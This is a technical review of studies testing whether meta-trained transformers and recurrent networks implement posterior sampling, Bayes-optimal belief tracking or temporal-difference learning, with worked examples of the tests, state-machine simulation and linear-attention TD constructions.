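An exact posterior sampler has X = 0 for every history and every arm. Small errors would make any trained network fail that standard, so Chen and colleagues tested a relaxed null hypothesis, that X averages to zero over randomly drawn tasks, histories and alterations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average. Rejecting this hypothesis indicates a systematic shift, though possibly a small one.

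All three models failed every sufficient-statistic test. For DPT, the p-values ran from about 2 × 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰⁰. DPT' also failed every martingale test. GDPT passed only two of the martingale tests, both on win-or-lose bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

These p-values depend on both the number of samples and the size of the shift. Since each test used 5,000 histories, we can estimate a standardized size from them. For DPT, the average shift was between about 0.08 and more than 0.5 standard deviations of X, measured on the combination of arms that shows it most clearly. The effect is consistent, but its standardized size doesn't show how many percentage points the probabilities moved.

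The failures had little visible effect on GDPT's regret, which closely followed that of Thompson sampling on Gaussian bandits. Its action probabilities still differed from Thompson sampling's on histories supplied to it. A regret curve that matches Thompson sampling's is therefore poor evidence that a network samples from a posterior.

Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of these failures. Ordinary transformers receive the position of each item in the history, so Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding DPT and DPT' to ignore order. They removed the position signals, let every item attend to every other, and averaged the results. On Gaussian bandits, sorting then had no effect, as the design guarantees, but the rebuilt models still failed every reward-replacement and martingale test. GDPT can't be changed this way because it has to predict each item from only the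 earlier ones.

It is less clear how far these failures extend to ordinary behavior. The altered histories have to differ in distribution from real ones, or X would automatically average to zero, and some of them are very unusual. If half of 50 random pulls are wins, the chance that every loss comes before every win is about 1 in 126 trillion. In the Gaussian test, the replacement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for real rewards. A network could approximate posterior sampling well on the histories it normally meets and still fail on these. A Bayesian agent that assumes the arms drift would also fail the sorting test, because it would rightly give recent pulls more weight. Chen and colleagues' condition assumes an agent that treats the arms as stable.

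The martingale test avoids altered histories, but the DPT' results are difficult to interpret. DPT' learns to predict the reward of the *best* arm, and the test feeds this prediction back as an ordinary pull. In the example above, an ideal DPT' would name B 45% of the time and generate rewards for it as if B were known to be better than A. Those rewards would be wins 77.5% of the time instead of 50%. Its average probability of choosing B would then rise from 0.45 to about 0.51 after one generated pull, so even a perfectly trained DPT' would fail the test. GDPT predicts ordinary pulls, so its failures are better evidence, although they come from only one starting history for each setting and length.

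### Histories on which the candidates disagree

Chen and colleagues' tests can reject posterior sampling but don't indicate what the network does instead. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) compare a network with several candidate algorithms to find the closest match. Good algorithms make similar choices on most histories, so Wu and colleagues searched for histories where the candidates disagree and selected them before testing any trained model.

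Their task is Bayesian tool selection. One of four answers is correct, and before answering, the agent can call any of six tools, each of which returns one of three results. The prompt gives the prior probabilities, the reliability and cost of each tool, and a limit on calls. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with the total cost of the calls. During a task, the agent never sees this reward and learns only from what the tools return. All these quantities vary between tasks, so a fixed sequence of calls won't work, but the tasks are small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly.

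The main candidates all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but differ in how they choose calls. Full planning considers every sequence of calls and results. The knowledge gradient, a one-step rule, picks the call that would most improve the answer if the agent had to answer right afterwards. A third candidate picks the call with the largest expected drop in uncertainty, and a fourth fixes the whole list of calls in advance.

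A simplified case shows why full planning and the one-step rule disagree. Suppose the four answers are equally likely and form two groups of two. A diagnostic tool identifies the correct group with 90% accuracy. Each group also has a specialist tool that returns the correct answer if it is in that group and a random result otherwise. After one call, the diagnostic gives a 45% chance of answering correctly and a specialist gives 50%, so the one-step rule calls a specialist. With two free calls, full planning starts with the diagnostic, because then calling the matching specialist gives a 90% chance, while starting with a specialist gives at most 67.5%.

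Wu and colleagues trained transformers with different rewards and no examples of correct actions. An outcome reward scores only the final result. Their process reward scores how much closer each call seems to bring the agent to an answer, and its main version gives a call no credit for later progress. They then tested the transformers on 1,024 histories where full planning and the one-step rule each ranked a different call clearly first.

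| Training signal | Chose as full planning does | Chose as the one-step rule does | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| One-step process reward | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of full planning | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The outcome-preserving reward also scores every step, but it adds only the change in a quantity that depends on the history. Over an episode these changes cancel except for a starting value that no action can affect, so the best actions stay the same. The one-step reward changes which actions are best, and the trained network's choices change to match. When Wu and colleagues increased the credit each call received for later progress, the trained networks moved from the one-step rule towards full planning. The best actions under the process reward shifted in the same way over the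 same range. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a text version, and it showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards, including on descriptions with new wording.

Another experiment changed the number of calls left from two to four but kept the evidence and the currently available actions fixed. Wu and colleagues measured how much the choices changed using total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance was 0.204 for full planning, 0.187 for the outcome-trained network and only 0.021 for the network with the one-step reward. The outcome-trained network's choices therefore depend on future opportunities. But the number of remaining calls is one of its inputs, so it could have learned how this number should affect each choice without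 simulating any future calls.

They also reordered the evidence, which leaves the correct belief unchanged. This shifted the action probabilities by 0.014 for the outcome-trained network and 0.016 for the other. Networks can evidently violate order invariance slightly, although the task and training differed from those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and the histories were much shorter.

The two networks also seemed to encode similar beliefs, since a linear probe recovered the Bayesian posterior from each with almost the same accuracy. Yet in the behavioral test, their decisions on the selected histories were mostly opposite, so finding a belief inside a network is not enough to predict how it acts.

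Wu and colleagues note that their method finds the nearest policy among the candidates and does not identify a unique internal algorithm. The outcome-trained network had an average distance of 0.043 from full planning, 0.182 from the one-step rule, and 0.081 from a planner they added that looks two calls ahead. If the candidates had not included full planning, the two-step planner would have been the nearest.

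### What choices can rule out and what they cannot establish

Behavioral evidence is firmest when an agent makes a choice that a candidate algorithm never would. In one of Wang and colleagues' bandit tasks, one of ten ordinary arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm for the remaining four pulls, which gives an average total of 20.55. Thompson sampling with the correct prior never pulls the eleventh arm, because that arm isn't the best one in any task. It searches the other ten and averages a total of 11. The network's first pull therefore rules out Thompson sampling on this task.

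Fitted models can also exclude candidate algorithms, though less directly. In another bandit, the reward probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a running-value rule, whose step size is its learning rate, to the network's choices. The fit was better when the learning rate could differ between groups of episodes, and the fitted rate was higher where the reward probabilities changed quickly. As a control, they applied the same analysis to an agent that used a fixed rate, and letting the rate differ did not improve the fit. These results count against a fixed learning rate, but they don't show that the network stores a learning rate, since a Bayesian estimate of how fast the arms change could have the same effect on its choices.

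Even if an agent's behavior perfectly matched one candidate algorithm, the match would not show how the agent computes its actions internally. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to build a transformer that follows an algorithm based on running totals, such as a softened version of UCB. One updates the totals one pull at a time and needs more layers for longer episodes. The other adds up the whole history at once and needs at most three blocks of layers, whatever the maximum episode length. Both can approximate the same action probabilities as closely as desired.

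Testing an agent on histories longer than those in training might hint at which algorithm it follows, because two networks that agree within the training range can fail differently outside it. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate UCB and Q-learning, then doubled the length of the history. The average error in action probabilities rose by 0.010 for UCB and by 0.051 for Q-learning, whose updates depend on earlier updates and can't generally be reduced to a sum. They take this as evidence that the imitation of Q-learning extends less well to long histories, but not as evidence of how either network works inside. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal states, as researchers did with a maze-trained transformer in which they found no path planning.

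## Comparing recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal solutions state by state

Researchers can record a recurrent network's hidden state after every step and compare it with the belief a Bayesian agent would hold after the same history. Ortega and colleagues' theory predicts that the two correspond in a fully trained agent. Mikulik and colleagues tested this prediction with state-machine simulation, a method they adapted from theoretical computer science.

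### How state-machine simulation works

A recurrent network with frozen weights is a state machine: given a state s and an input x, it produces an output f(x, s) and a next state g(x, s). A Bayes-optimal bandit player has the same form. Its state is the number of wins and losses on each arm, g adds 1 to one of these counts, and f gives the arm to pull.

Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates each state of N into a state of M so that

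g_M(x, φ(s)) = φ(g_N(x, s))

f_M(x, φ(s)) = f_N(x, s)

for every input x and every state s that N can reach. The first equation means that translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then translating. The second means that the translated state produces the same output. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

If states were compared in only one direction, some agents that clearly don't track beliefs would pass. The states of a network that stores the complete history translate perfectly into wins and losses, because these can be counted from the history. The network hasn't counted them itself, however, and the reverse translation, from beliefs to network states, fails. A network with no memory passes that reverse test because every belief translates perfectly into its one state, but that state contains no information,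 so it can't be translated back into beliefs.

Hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers, and nobody can check every history, so Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version of the test:

1. Run both agents on the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, the trained network chooses the arms, and the experimenters feed its actions and rewards to the Bayesian player as well.
2. Reduce the network's state to as many numbers as the Bayesian state has, which is two to four in these tasks. Principal component analysis does this by finding the directions in which the states vary most. Rescale the directions to equal variance.
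3. Train a small neural network φ to predict the Bayesian state from the reduced network state, and another to predict in the opposite direction. Use 500 episodes for training and 500 others for testing.
4. Measure the state dissimilarity, which is the mean squared error between the predicted states and the actual ones.
5. Measure the output dissimilarity. Put the translated state into the other agent and compare the output with that of the original agent.

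When φ maps beliefs to network states, the last step is an intervention. The experimenters overwrite the leading components of the network's state with the translated belief, set the remaining components to their averages, and observe the output. This replaces the whole state at once, so it doesn't test whether any single variable, such as the number of wins on arm 1, has the right effect.

The output measure is strict for prediction tasks, where it is zero only if the two agents give identical probabilities. For bandits, several policies may be optimal, so Mikulik and colleagues compare average rewards instead. This test is much weaker, and the greedy agent in the two-pull example would nearly pass it.

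### Results on fourteen small tasks

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the agent predicted the next coin toss, the next of three symbols, or the next draw from an exponential or Gaussian distribution with an unknown parameter. The other four were two-armed bandits with win-or-lose or Gaussian rewards. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM keeps two vectors between steps, so the memory states contained 64 and 512 numbers. The Bayesian bandit player used Gittins indices, with future rewards discounted by 5% per step.

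Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task. The networks behaved differently early in training, and they learned different parts of the episode at different times, but all ended up behaving almost exactly like the Bayesian agent. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a network that received only the last few steps as input, performance fell sharply. Extending this window to the length of the episode restored nearly all of the performance in some tasks, but in others performance leveled off below the LSTM's.

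The structural comparison gave less even results. When φ translated network states into beliefs, state dissimilarity was low in almost all tasks and output dissimilarity was low for both prediction and bandits, so the Bayesian agent simulates the network well. In the opposite direction, the outputs didn't always match, so the network does not always simulate the Bayesian agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues therefore found only part of the equivalence suggested by their title, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

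The memory state varies mainly along a few directions even in untrained networks, where the two to four leading components captured 93–98% of the variation. The same number of components captured 88–97% in trained networks. This would be expected if the trained networks stored little besides the sufficient statistic, but it isn't further evidence of a compact belief because it also occurs without training. The network may also use the remaining components to choose its output, in which case setting them to their averages would cause part of the mismatch.

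### Two histories with one belief

Mikulik and colleagues think the mismatch arises mainly because the translation from network states to beliefs is not injective, meaning that it can send two different states to the same belief. This happens if the network keeps separate states for histories that should lead to a single belief.

A memory with one number shows the problem. Let h start at 0 and follow the rule

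h ← h/3 + x,

where x is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. After heads-tails-heads, h is 0.78. After tails-heads-heads it is 1.22, and after heads-heads-tails it is −0.56. A Bayesian with a uniform prior has the same belief after all three, namely two heads and one tail, with a 3/5 probability of heads on the next toss. Translating from h to the belief is easy, since all three numbers can map to the same counts. The reverse translation receives "two heads, one tail" and has to return a single number. Training on squared error makes it return the average, 0.48, which matches none of the three. Of all histories with three tosses, the one closest to 0.48 is tails-tails-heads, for which the correct forecast is 2/5. A network that received this translated state could therefore make the wrong prediction, even if it predicts perfectly from its own states.

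The training objective doesn't reward a compact memory, so even a perfectly trained network can distinguish between histories that a more compact memory would treat as the same. Mikulik and colleagues infer from the pattern of dissimilarities that their networks do this, and describe it as the most likely cause of those dissimilarities.

A more awkward result is that untrained networks also had low state dissimilarity in the bandit tasks, and training often made no significant difference to it. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", named after reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a recurrent network with its random weights and train only a readout. Random weights mix each input into the hidden state and rarely bring two different histories to exactly the same point, so the state preserves the history. The rule for h in the same example also does this without any learning,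 since no two histories of any length give the same h. A flexible φ can then learn to calculate the counts from the stored history, in which case the counting happens in φ rather than in the network. If the rule were h ← h + x instead, h would itself be the number of heads minus the number of tails.

An untrained network may store the whole history in its state, so low state dissimilarity from network to belief is weak evidence that training has produced anything Bayesian. Comparing outputs helps to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, because an untrained network can't use the stored history to choose arms well.

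### Adding a module that learns to predict

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the comparison to six classes of tasks, including some where the hidden facts change during an episode. They trained a standard agent modeled on *RL²* and a predictive agent. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units. The standard agent learns all its weights from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network takes the bottleneck's output and learns from reward how to act. The bottleneck represents the mean and spread of a probability distribution, and a penalty discourages this distribution from changing much between steps, to imitate Bayesian updating.

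The Tiger task illustrates the kind of belief involved. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the treasure's door, and −1 each time it listens for the tiger. In the easier version, listening indicates the correct side 80% of the time. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91% sure that the treasure is behind it. One report makes it 80% sure, and two reports that agree make it 94% sure. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of left and right reports, so "left" and "left, right, left" lead to the same belief.

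In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, which makes older reports less reliable. After a left report followed by a right one, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 42% instead of 50%. The Bayesian agent must therefore treat the two orders of reports differently, so a network that is sensitive to order isn't necessarily storing more than it needs.

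The standard agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most tasks but fell short on the oracle bandit and on the hardest version of dynamic Tiger, where listening is only 70% accurate. The predictive agent came close to the optimum on both. The table shows the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, that Kuo and colleagues measured in the bottleneck layer for one version of each task class. The rows use different belief variables, so the values are best compared between the two agents on the same task.

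| Task | Network to belief: standard agent | Network to belief: predictive agent | Belief to network: standard agent | Belief to network: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
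| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the belief-to-network direction, the predictive agent has the lower error in every row. In the network-to-belief direction, the standard agent does about as well as the predictive agent on the dynamic bandit and better on both Tiger tasks. An experimenter who only decoded beliefs from the bottleneck would have concluded that the standard agent was at least as Bayesian as the predictive agent on these three tasks.

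The standard agent's extra distinctions did not always affect its actions. On dynamic Tiger with 80% accuracy, the output dissimilarity from belief to network was 0.020 for both agents. A translated belief evidently worked about as well in the standard agent's bottleneck as in the predictive agent's, although it was further from the standard agent's usual states.

Errors in this direction also depend on how widely a network's activations vary. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states to remove this effect. Kuo and colleagues describe no such step, so differences in scale could account for some of the gap between their agents. Prediction also helped the bottleneck far more consistently than the recurrent layer. On the two-armed bandit, the belief-to-network error in the recurrent layer was higher in the predictive agent, at 0.21 against 0.11. The recurrent memory of a predictive agent can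 still contain much more than a belief, with the compact version appearing only at the bottleneck.

### Failure on the oracle bandit

The oracle bandit is a variant of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task, with six pulls instead of five. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a reward equal to a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 gives 5 and the other ordinary arms give 1. Without discounting, pulling the oracle once and then the winning arm five times earns a total of 25.55 on average, while searching the ten ordinary arms one after another earns 14.4.

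The standard agent learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the answer consistently. The payoffs suggest how training could produce this behavior. An agent that consults the oracle, ignores the answer and then searches earns 11.55, less than one that never consults the oracle. But an agent that uses the answer in about one episode in five, and searches in the others, earns as much as one that never consults it. Reward can therefore maintain the habit of consulting the oracle long before the agent uses its answers reliably.

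Kuo and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor internal representation, and their measurements fit this explanation. In the standard agent, the network-to-belief error was 0.005 in the recurrent layer and 0.065 in the bottleneck, although both values varied widely between training runs. The oracle's answer may have entered the recurrent layer but been partly lost before it reached the layers that choose the action. Finding the answer in the recurrent layer doesn't show that the agent had learned to interpret it, because an untrained recurrent layer could preserve it just as well.

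Wang and colleagues' agent solved the original version of the task, so the failure doesn't establish a general limit on training by reward. According to Kuo and colleagues, that version gave the agent the oracle's information in a more structured form. Wang and colleagues also used an LSTM, while Kuo and colleagues used a simpler recurrent layer.

Letting reward also train the predictive agent's recurrent layer brought no consistent improvement, which suggests that the prediction objective accounts for most of the benefit of the agent's design. But prediction alone wasn't enough on the oracle bandit. When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty on changes to the distribution, the output dissimilarity from belief to network rose from 0.03 to 0.59. The size of the bottleneck mattered less, since across a range of 1 to 32 dimensions, performance and the match with Bayesian beliefs were poor only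 with two or fewer.

The predictive agent also performed better when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy and tested them with 80% accuracy. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to the optimum, while the standard agent's was −25.6. They attribute this to better belief states, but the standard agent had learned the training task less well, which could explain part of the difference.

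The predictive agent can't show what reward training alone produces, because its designers gave it a component in the form of a belief. Other designs make this component more explicit. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) divides the agent into a module that learns an approximate belief about the task and a policy that acts on it. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a policy that reads an estimate μ and an uncertainty Σ instead of the raw hidden state. Outputs labeled μ and Σ may still not form a correct Bayesian belief, so a comparison with the exact belief would be just as useful for such agents.

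### What decoding a belief leaves out

Many studies measure only whether an observer can recover the belief from the network, which corresponds to the network-to-belief state dissimilarity. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. They trained each network by Q-learning on a single environment with hidden facts, rather than meta-training it across a family of tasks.

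One environment was a T-shaped maze. A signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a long corridor, and the agent must remember it. For a corridor of length 50, the mutual information and the return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return.

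These totals are less informative than they look. The maximum of 6.67 bits comes from 102 equally likely states, 51 positions in each of two mazes. Only one bit is about the direction of the turn, and the rest are about position. A network could therefore reach 5.67 bits by tracking its position perfectly while forgetting which way to turn. A network that stores the complete history would reach the maximum, because the history determines the belief.

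A further experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues avoids this problem. They added hidden variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, and gave the network noisy observations of them. During training, the mutual information between the network's memory and the relevant part of the belief rose, while that for the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued long after the network had reached the optimal policy. A network that only recorded its inputs would have kept both kinds of information, so training must have changed what the memory retains. But the selection was incomplete. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network had more information about them than about the relevant ones, partly because there was more to know about them.

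In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied networks that estimate future reward without choosing actions. The tasks came from experiments in which mice smell an odor and receive a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials omit the reward, so a mouse that has waited a while can't tell whether the reward is late or isn't coming. The Bayesian belief in this version is a list of 25 probabilities. After training, a linear readout from networks with 50 units explained 67% of the variance in these probabilities, compared with 41% before training.

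A network with only two units could estimate future reward accurately even though its state contained much less of the belief, so accurate estimates don't require a full belief state. The reservoir effect also appeared in this different kind of task. Some untrained networks with suitably scaled random weights supported both accurate value estimates and belief decoding once Hennig and colleagues had trained the readouts.

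Hennig and colleagues also examined how the hidden state changes when no odor or reward arrives. After an odor, a Bayesian belief takes at least 14 time steps to return to its resting state, because a reward may still arrive until then. After a reward it takes 10 steps, the minimum wait before the next odor. Every trained network with 50 units also took longer to settle after an odor than after a reward, and this pattern distinguished trained networks from untrained ones more reliably than decoding did. The test doesn't use a trained decoder, so its result can't reflect computation done by the decoder instead of the network. But it checks only one feature of the belief's dynamics, so a network could pass it and still update its state incorrectly in other situations.

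### How far the networks track Bayesian beliefs

On small tasks with known solutions, trained recurrent networks usually keep enough information to recover the Bayesian belief, and their outputs are close to those of a Bayesian agent. In that sense, it is fair to say that they track Bayes-optimal beliefs. For agents trained by reward alone, however, the evidence is against the stronger claim that the hidden state is a belief and nothing more. On Kuo and colleagues' tasks, these agents' recurrent states failed the belief-to-network comparison even when their returns were nearly optimal.

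State-machine simulation also doesn't show how an agent represents its belief. Because φ can be a complicated nonlinear function, an agent that stores wins and losses would count as equivalent to one that stores each arm's average and number of pulls. Nor can comparing states show whether a network has learned the right prior. Mikulik and colleagues trained some networks on coins of every bias with equal probability, and others on coins that mostly favored tails. If the first toss lands heads, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 in the first case and 2/7 in the second. But both Bayesian agents update their counts in the same way, so only the outputs can show whether a network's prior is right.

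We also can't tell from a matching belief whether the agent plans ahead from it or applies a stored rule. An agent that plans and one that applies a stored rule are the same state machine if they use the same counts and choose the same arms. Nor does an accurate belief show that the network represents the transition probabilities separately, since outer training can build their effect into the rule that updates the belief. Alver and Precup (2021) disagree in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* They argue that a network with accurate belief states must also model the transitions and rewards of its task, and they use this to explain the apparently model-based choices of Wang and colleagues' agent.

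Alver and Precup's experiments are also too simple to support a strong claim. They trained one agent normally and another with its memory erased between episodes. After the first episode, they told the second agent which task it was in. The two agents behaved alike, so they concluded that the normal agent's memory acts as a belief about the task. But each environment had only two tasks. In the bandit, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, so a single pull identified the task. Remembering which arm gave the reward would be enough for perfect play from then on, even if the network never represented a probability.

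Evidence from larger problems is scarce because the comparison requires an exact Bayesian solution. The evidence also comes from recurrent networks, whereas small decision-pretrained transformers failed Chen and colleagues' tests of posterior sampling. Even for recurrent networks, the causal evidence comes only from experiments that replaced whole states. Neither Mikulik and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues changed just one count inside a network to test whether its choices shifted by the amount Bayes' rule predicts.

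## Temporal-difference learning in the weights of small transformers

When a transformer has few enough weights, researchers can read its algorithm directly from them, without a probe or a translation between states. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for networks that perform policy evaluation. They constructed weights that make each layer carry out one step of temporal-difference (TD) learning, then trained similar networks from random weights and found nearly the same structure. Later papers extend the construction to more realistic attention and to control. The papers differ in their evidence for three separate claims: that suitable weights exist, that training would stay at them, and that they appear after training.

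### The TD(0) update

The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. TD learning estimates this value without waiting for all the later rewards to arrive. Suppose each state s has a vector of features φ(s), and the estimated value is w·φ(s) for some weight vector w. When the agent moves from S to S′ and receives reward R, the simplest version, TD(0), computes the TD error

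δ = R + γ w·φ(S′) − w·φ(S)

and changes the weights by

w ← w + α δ φ(S),

where α is the step size. The error compares the old estimate for S with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is known as bootstrapping. A batch version computes the errors for n stored transitions using the same w, then averages the n changes.

In a two-state chain, state A leads to B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with reward 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If the features are φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), the two entries of w are the value estimates for A and B. If α = 1 and each update averages over the two transitions, the update moves each estimate by half its TD error.

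Both estimates start at 0. In the first update, A's error is 0 and B's is 1, so the estimates become (0, 0.5). In the second, A's error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and B's is 0.5, which gives (0.225, 0.75). The third update gives (0.45, 0.875), and further updates approach (0.9, 1). A's estimate starts to rise one update after B's because the reward affects A's error only through B's estimate.

TD is called a semi-gradient method because it treats the target R + γ w·φ(S′) as fixed when taking the gradient of the squared TD error, even though the target also depends on w. Taking the full gradient gives the residual gradient algorithm, which replaces the final φ(S) in the update with φ(S) − γφ(S′). On the chain, its second update gives (0.225, 0.548) instead of TD's (0.225, 0.75). A's estimate is below 0.9 times B's, and lowering B's estimate is one way to close that gap, so residual gradient raises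 B's estimate less than TD does, even though that estimate is already too low.

TD isn't gradient descent on any other loss either. In gradient descent on a smooth loss, B's estimate must affect A's update exactly as much as A's estimate affects B's. On the chain, raising B's estimate by 1 adds 0.45 to A's next update, while raising A's estimate doesn't change B's update. This asymmetry is relevant to whether a network that runs TD is optimizing an internal objective.

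### One attention layer as one TD step

Attention lets each position in a transformer's input collect information from the other positions, weighted by a score for each pair. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax. Wang, Blaser and colleagues use linear attention, which skips this step and is easier to analyze.

Their input is a matrix Z with one column per transition. Each column contains the features of the state, the features of the next state already multiplied by γ, and the reward. A final column contains the features of the query state, whose value the network should estimate, with zeros below. For the chain with A as the query, the matrix is

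| Row | A → B | B → end | Query A |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, first feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State, second feature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted next state, first feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted next state, second feature | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each layer updates the matrix by

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z).

M is a fixed mask that stops the query column from passing information to any column. The matrices P and Q contain the layer's weights. Q sets the score for each pair of columns, and P sets what a column passes on. In the construction, P has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere, so each column passes on only its last entry, and only the last row of Z changes. If each state has d features, the top-left d × d block of Q is −I, where I is the identity matrix, the block to its right is I, and the rest is zero. The score between columns i and j is then φᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ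 − φⱼ), where φ′ is the next state's features.

Write yⱼ for the last entry of column j. Each layer changes it to

yⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ).

At the start, each yᵢ is a reward, which is also the TD error when all the estimates are 0. The average of yᵢφᵢ is the change that batch TD would make to w. Multiplying this change by γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ gives the resulting change in the TD error of transition j, which the layer adds to yⱼ. After every layer, therefore, the last row contains the TD errors for the updated w, although the network never stores w itself. The query column has no reward and no next state, so its last entry is −w·φ(s), and reversing the sign gives the value estimate.

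On the chain, the last row develops as follows:

| Layers completed | A → B | B → end | Query A | Output for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.3375 | 0.125 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

In the second layer, for example, the query's score is −1 with the first column and 0 with the second, so its last entry changes by ½ × 0.45 × (−1) = −0.225. The outputs match the estimates for A calculated by hand. They also agree with the general theorem of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, which states that the output after l layers is w_l·φ(s), with w₀ = 0 and

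w_{l+1} = w_l + (1/n) C_l Σᵢ (Rᵢ + γ w_l·φ′ᵢ − w_l·φᵢ) φᵢ.

The example uses C_l = I, n = 2 and zero features for the end of the episode. In general, C_l can be any d × d matrix, and its transpose replaces I in the two blocks of Q. Setting C_l = αI gives ordinary TD with step size α, and other choices make the steps larger in some directions than in others.

The number of layers limits the number of updates. Fifteen layers would bring the chain's estimates to about 0.8996 and 0.99997. Wang, Blaser and colleagues ran a 15-layer network on 300 random tasks with 5 to 10 states each, varying the transitions, rewards, features and policies. The network used the same weights for every task, and its average error fell as the context grew longer. But they took these weights from the construction rather than from training, and they generated the rewards so that some w could match the true values exactly.

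Similar networks can implement other algorithms. The residual gradient algorithm needs only two more nonzero blocks in Q. TD(λ), which also adjusts the estimates of states visited earlier, needs a different mask. A version of TD for average reward needs two sets of attention weights and an extra row of memory.

### Weights found after training

For their main experiment, Wang, Blaser and colleagues used a three-layer network whose layers shared the same two matrices, P and Q. With four features per state, each matrix is 9 × 9, so the network had 162 trainable weights. They set the weights to small random values and let training change every entry.

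The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment in which most states lead one or two places ahead. Each chain had 10 states and its own transition probabilities, rewards and features. The network received 30 transitions and a query state. Outer training also used TD, moving the network's output for a state towards the reward plus γ times its output for the next state. This objective encourages accurate value estimates but doesn't specify how the network should compute them.

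After 4,000 tasks, the learned matrices closely resembled the construction with C = I. In averages over 30 runs, the bottom-right entry of P dominated the matrix, the two diagonals in Q approached −1 and 1, and the other entries stayed near zero. Wang, Blaser and colleagues rescaled both matrices before comparing them and reversed their signs where necessary. Reversing both signs leaves the network unchanged, and rescaling affects only the step size, so the comparison tests the form of the update but not its step size.

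The weights are more direct evidence than a quantity decoded from activations. The network consists only of P, Q and fixed operations, so anyone who knows the weights can write down the whole computation. Only the small remaining entries leave room for disagreement. The researchers also compared the trained networks' outputs with those of batch TD with a fitted step size. The value estimates were close, and they responded to changes in the query's features in nearly the same way.

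Training could have produced residual gradient instead of TD, because the entries of Q that residual gradient uses were free to change. Those entries stayed near zero, possibly because TD makes more progress in three layers. On the two-state chain, three updates of residual gradient reach only (0.359, 0.653), compared with (0.45, 0.875) for TD. Training couldn't have produced TD(λ), because the mask was fixed.

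The result held up under several changes to the experiment:

- Networks with two or four layers learned the same form, and the match improved with depth.
- Wang, Blaser and colleagues also built tasks from CartPole, a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart. They varied the physics, rewards and features, lengthened the context to 250 transitions, and again found the TD structure, with some noise.
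- When each of three layers had its own weights, the first layer came close to the construction, but in deeper layers the block of Q that handles the next state faded.

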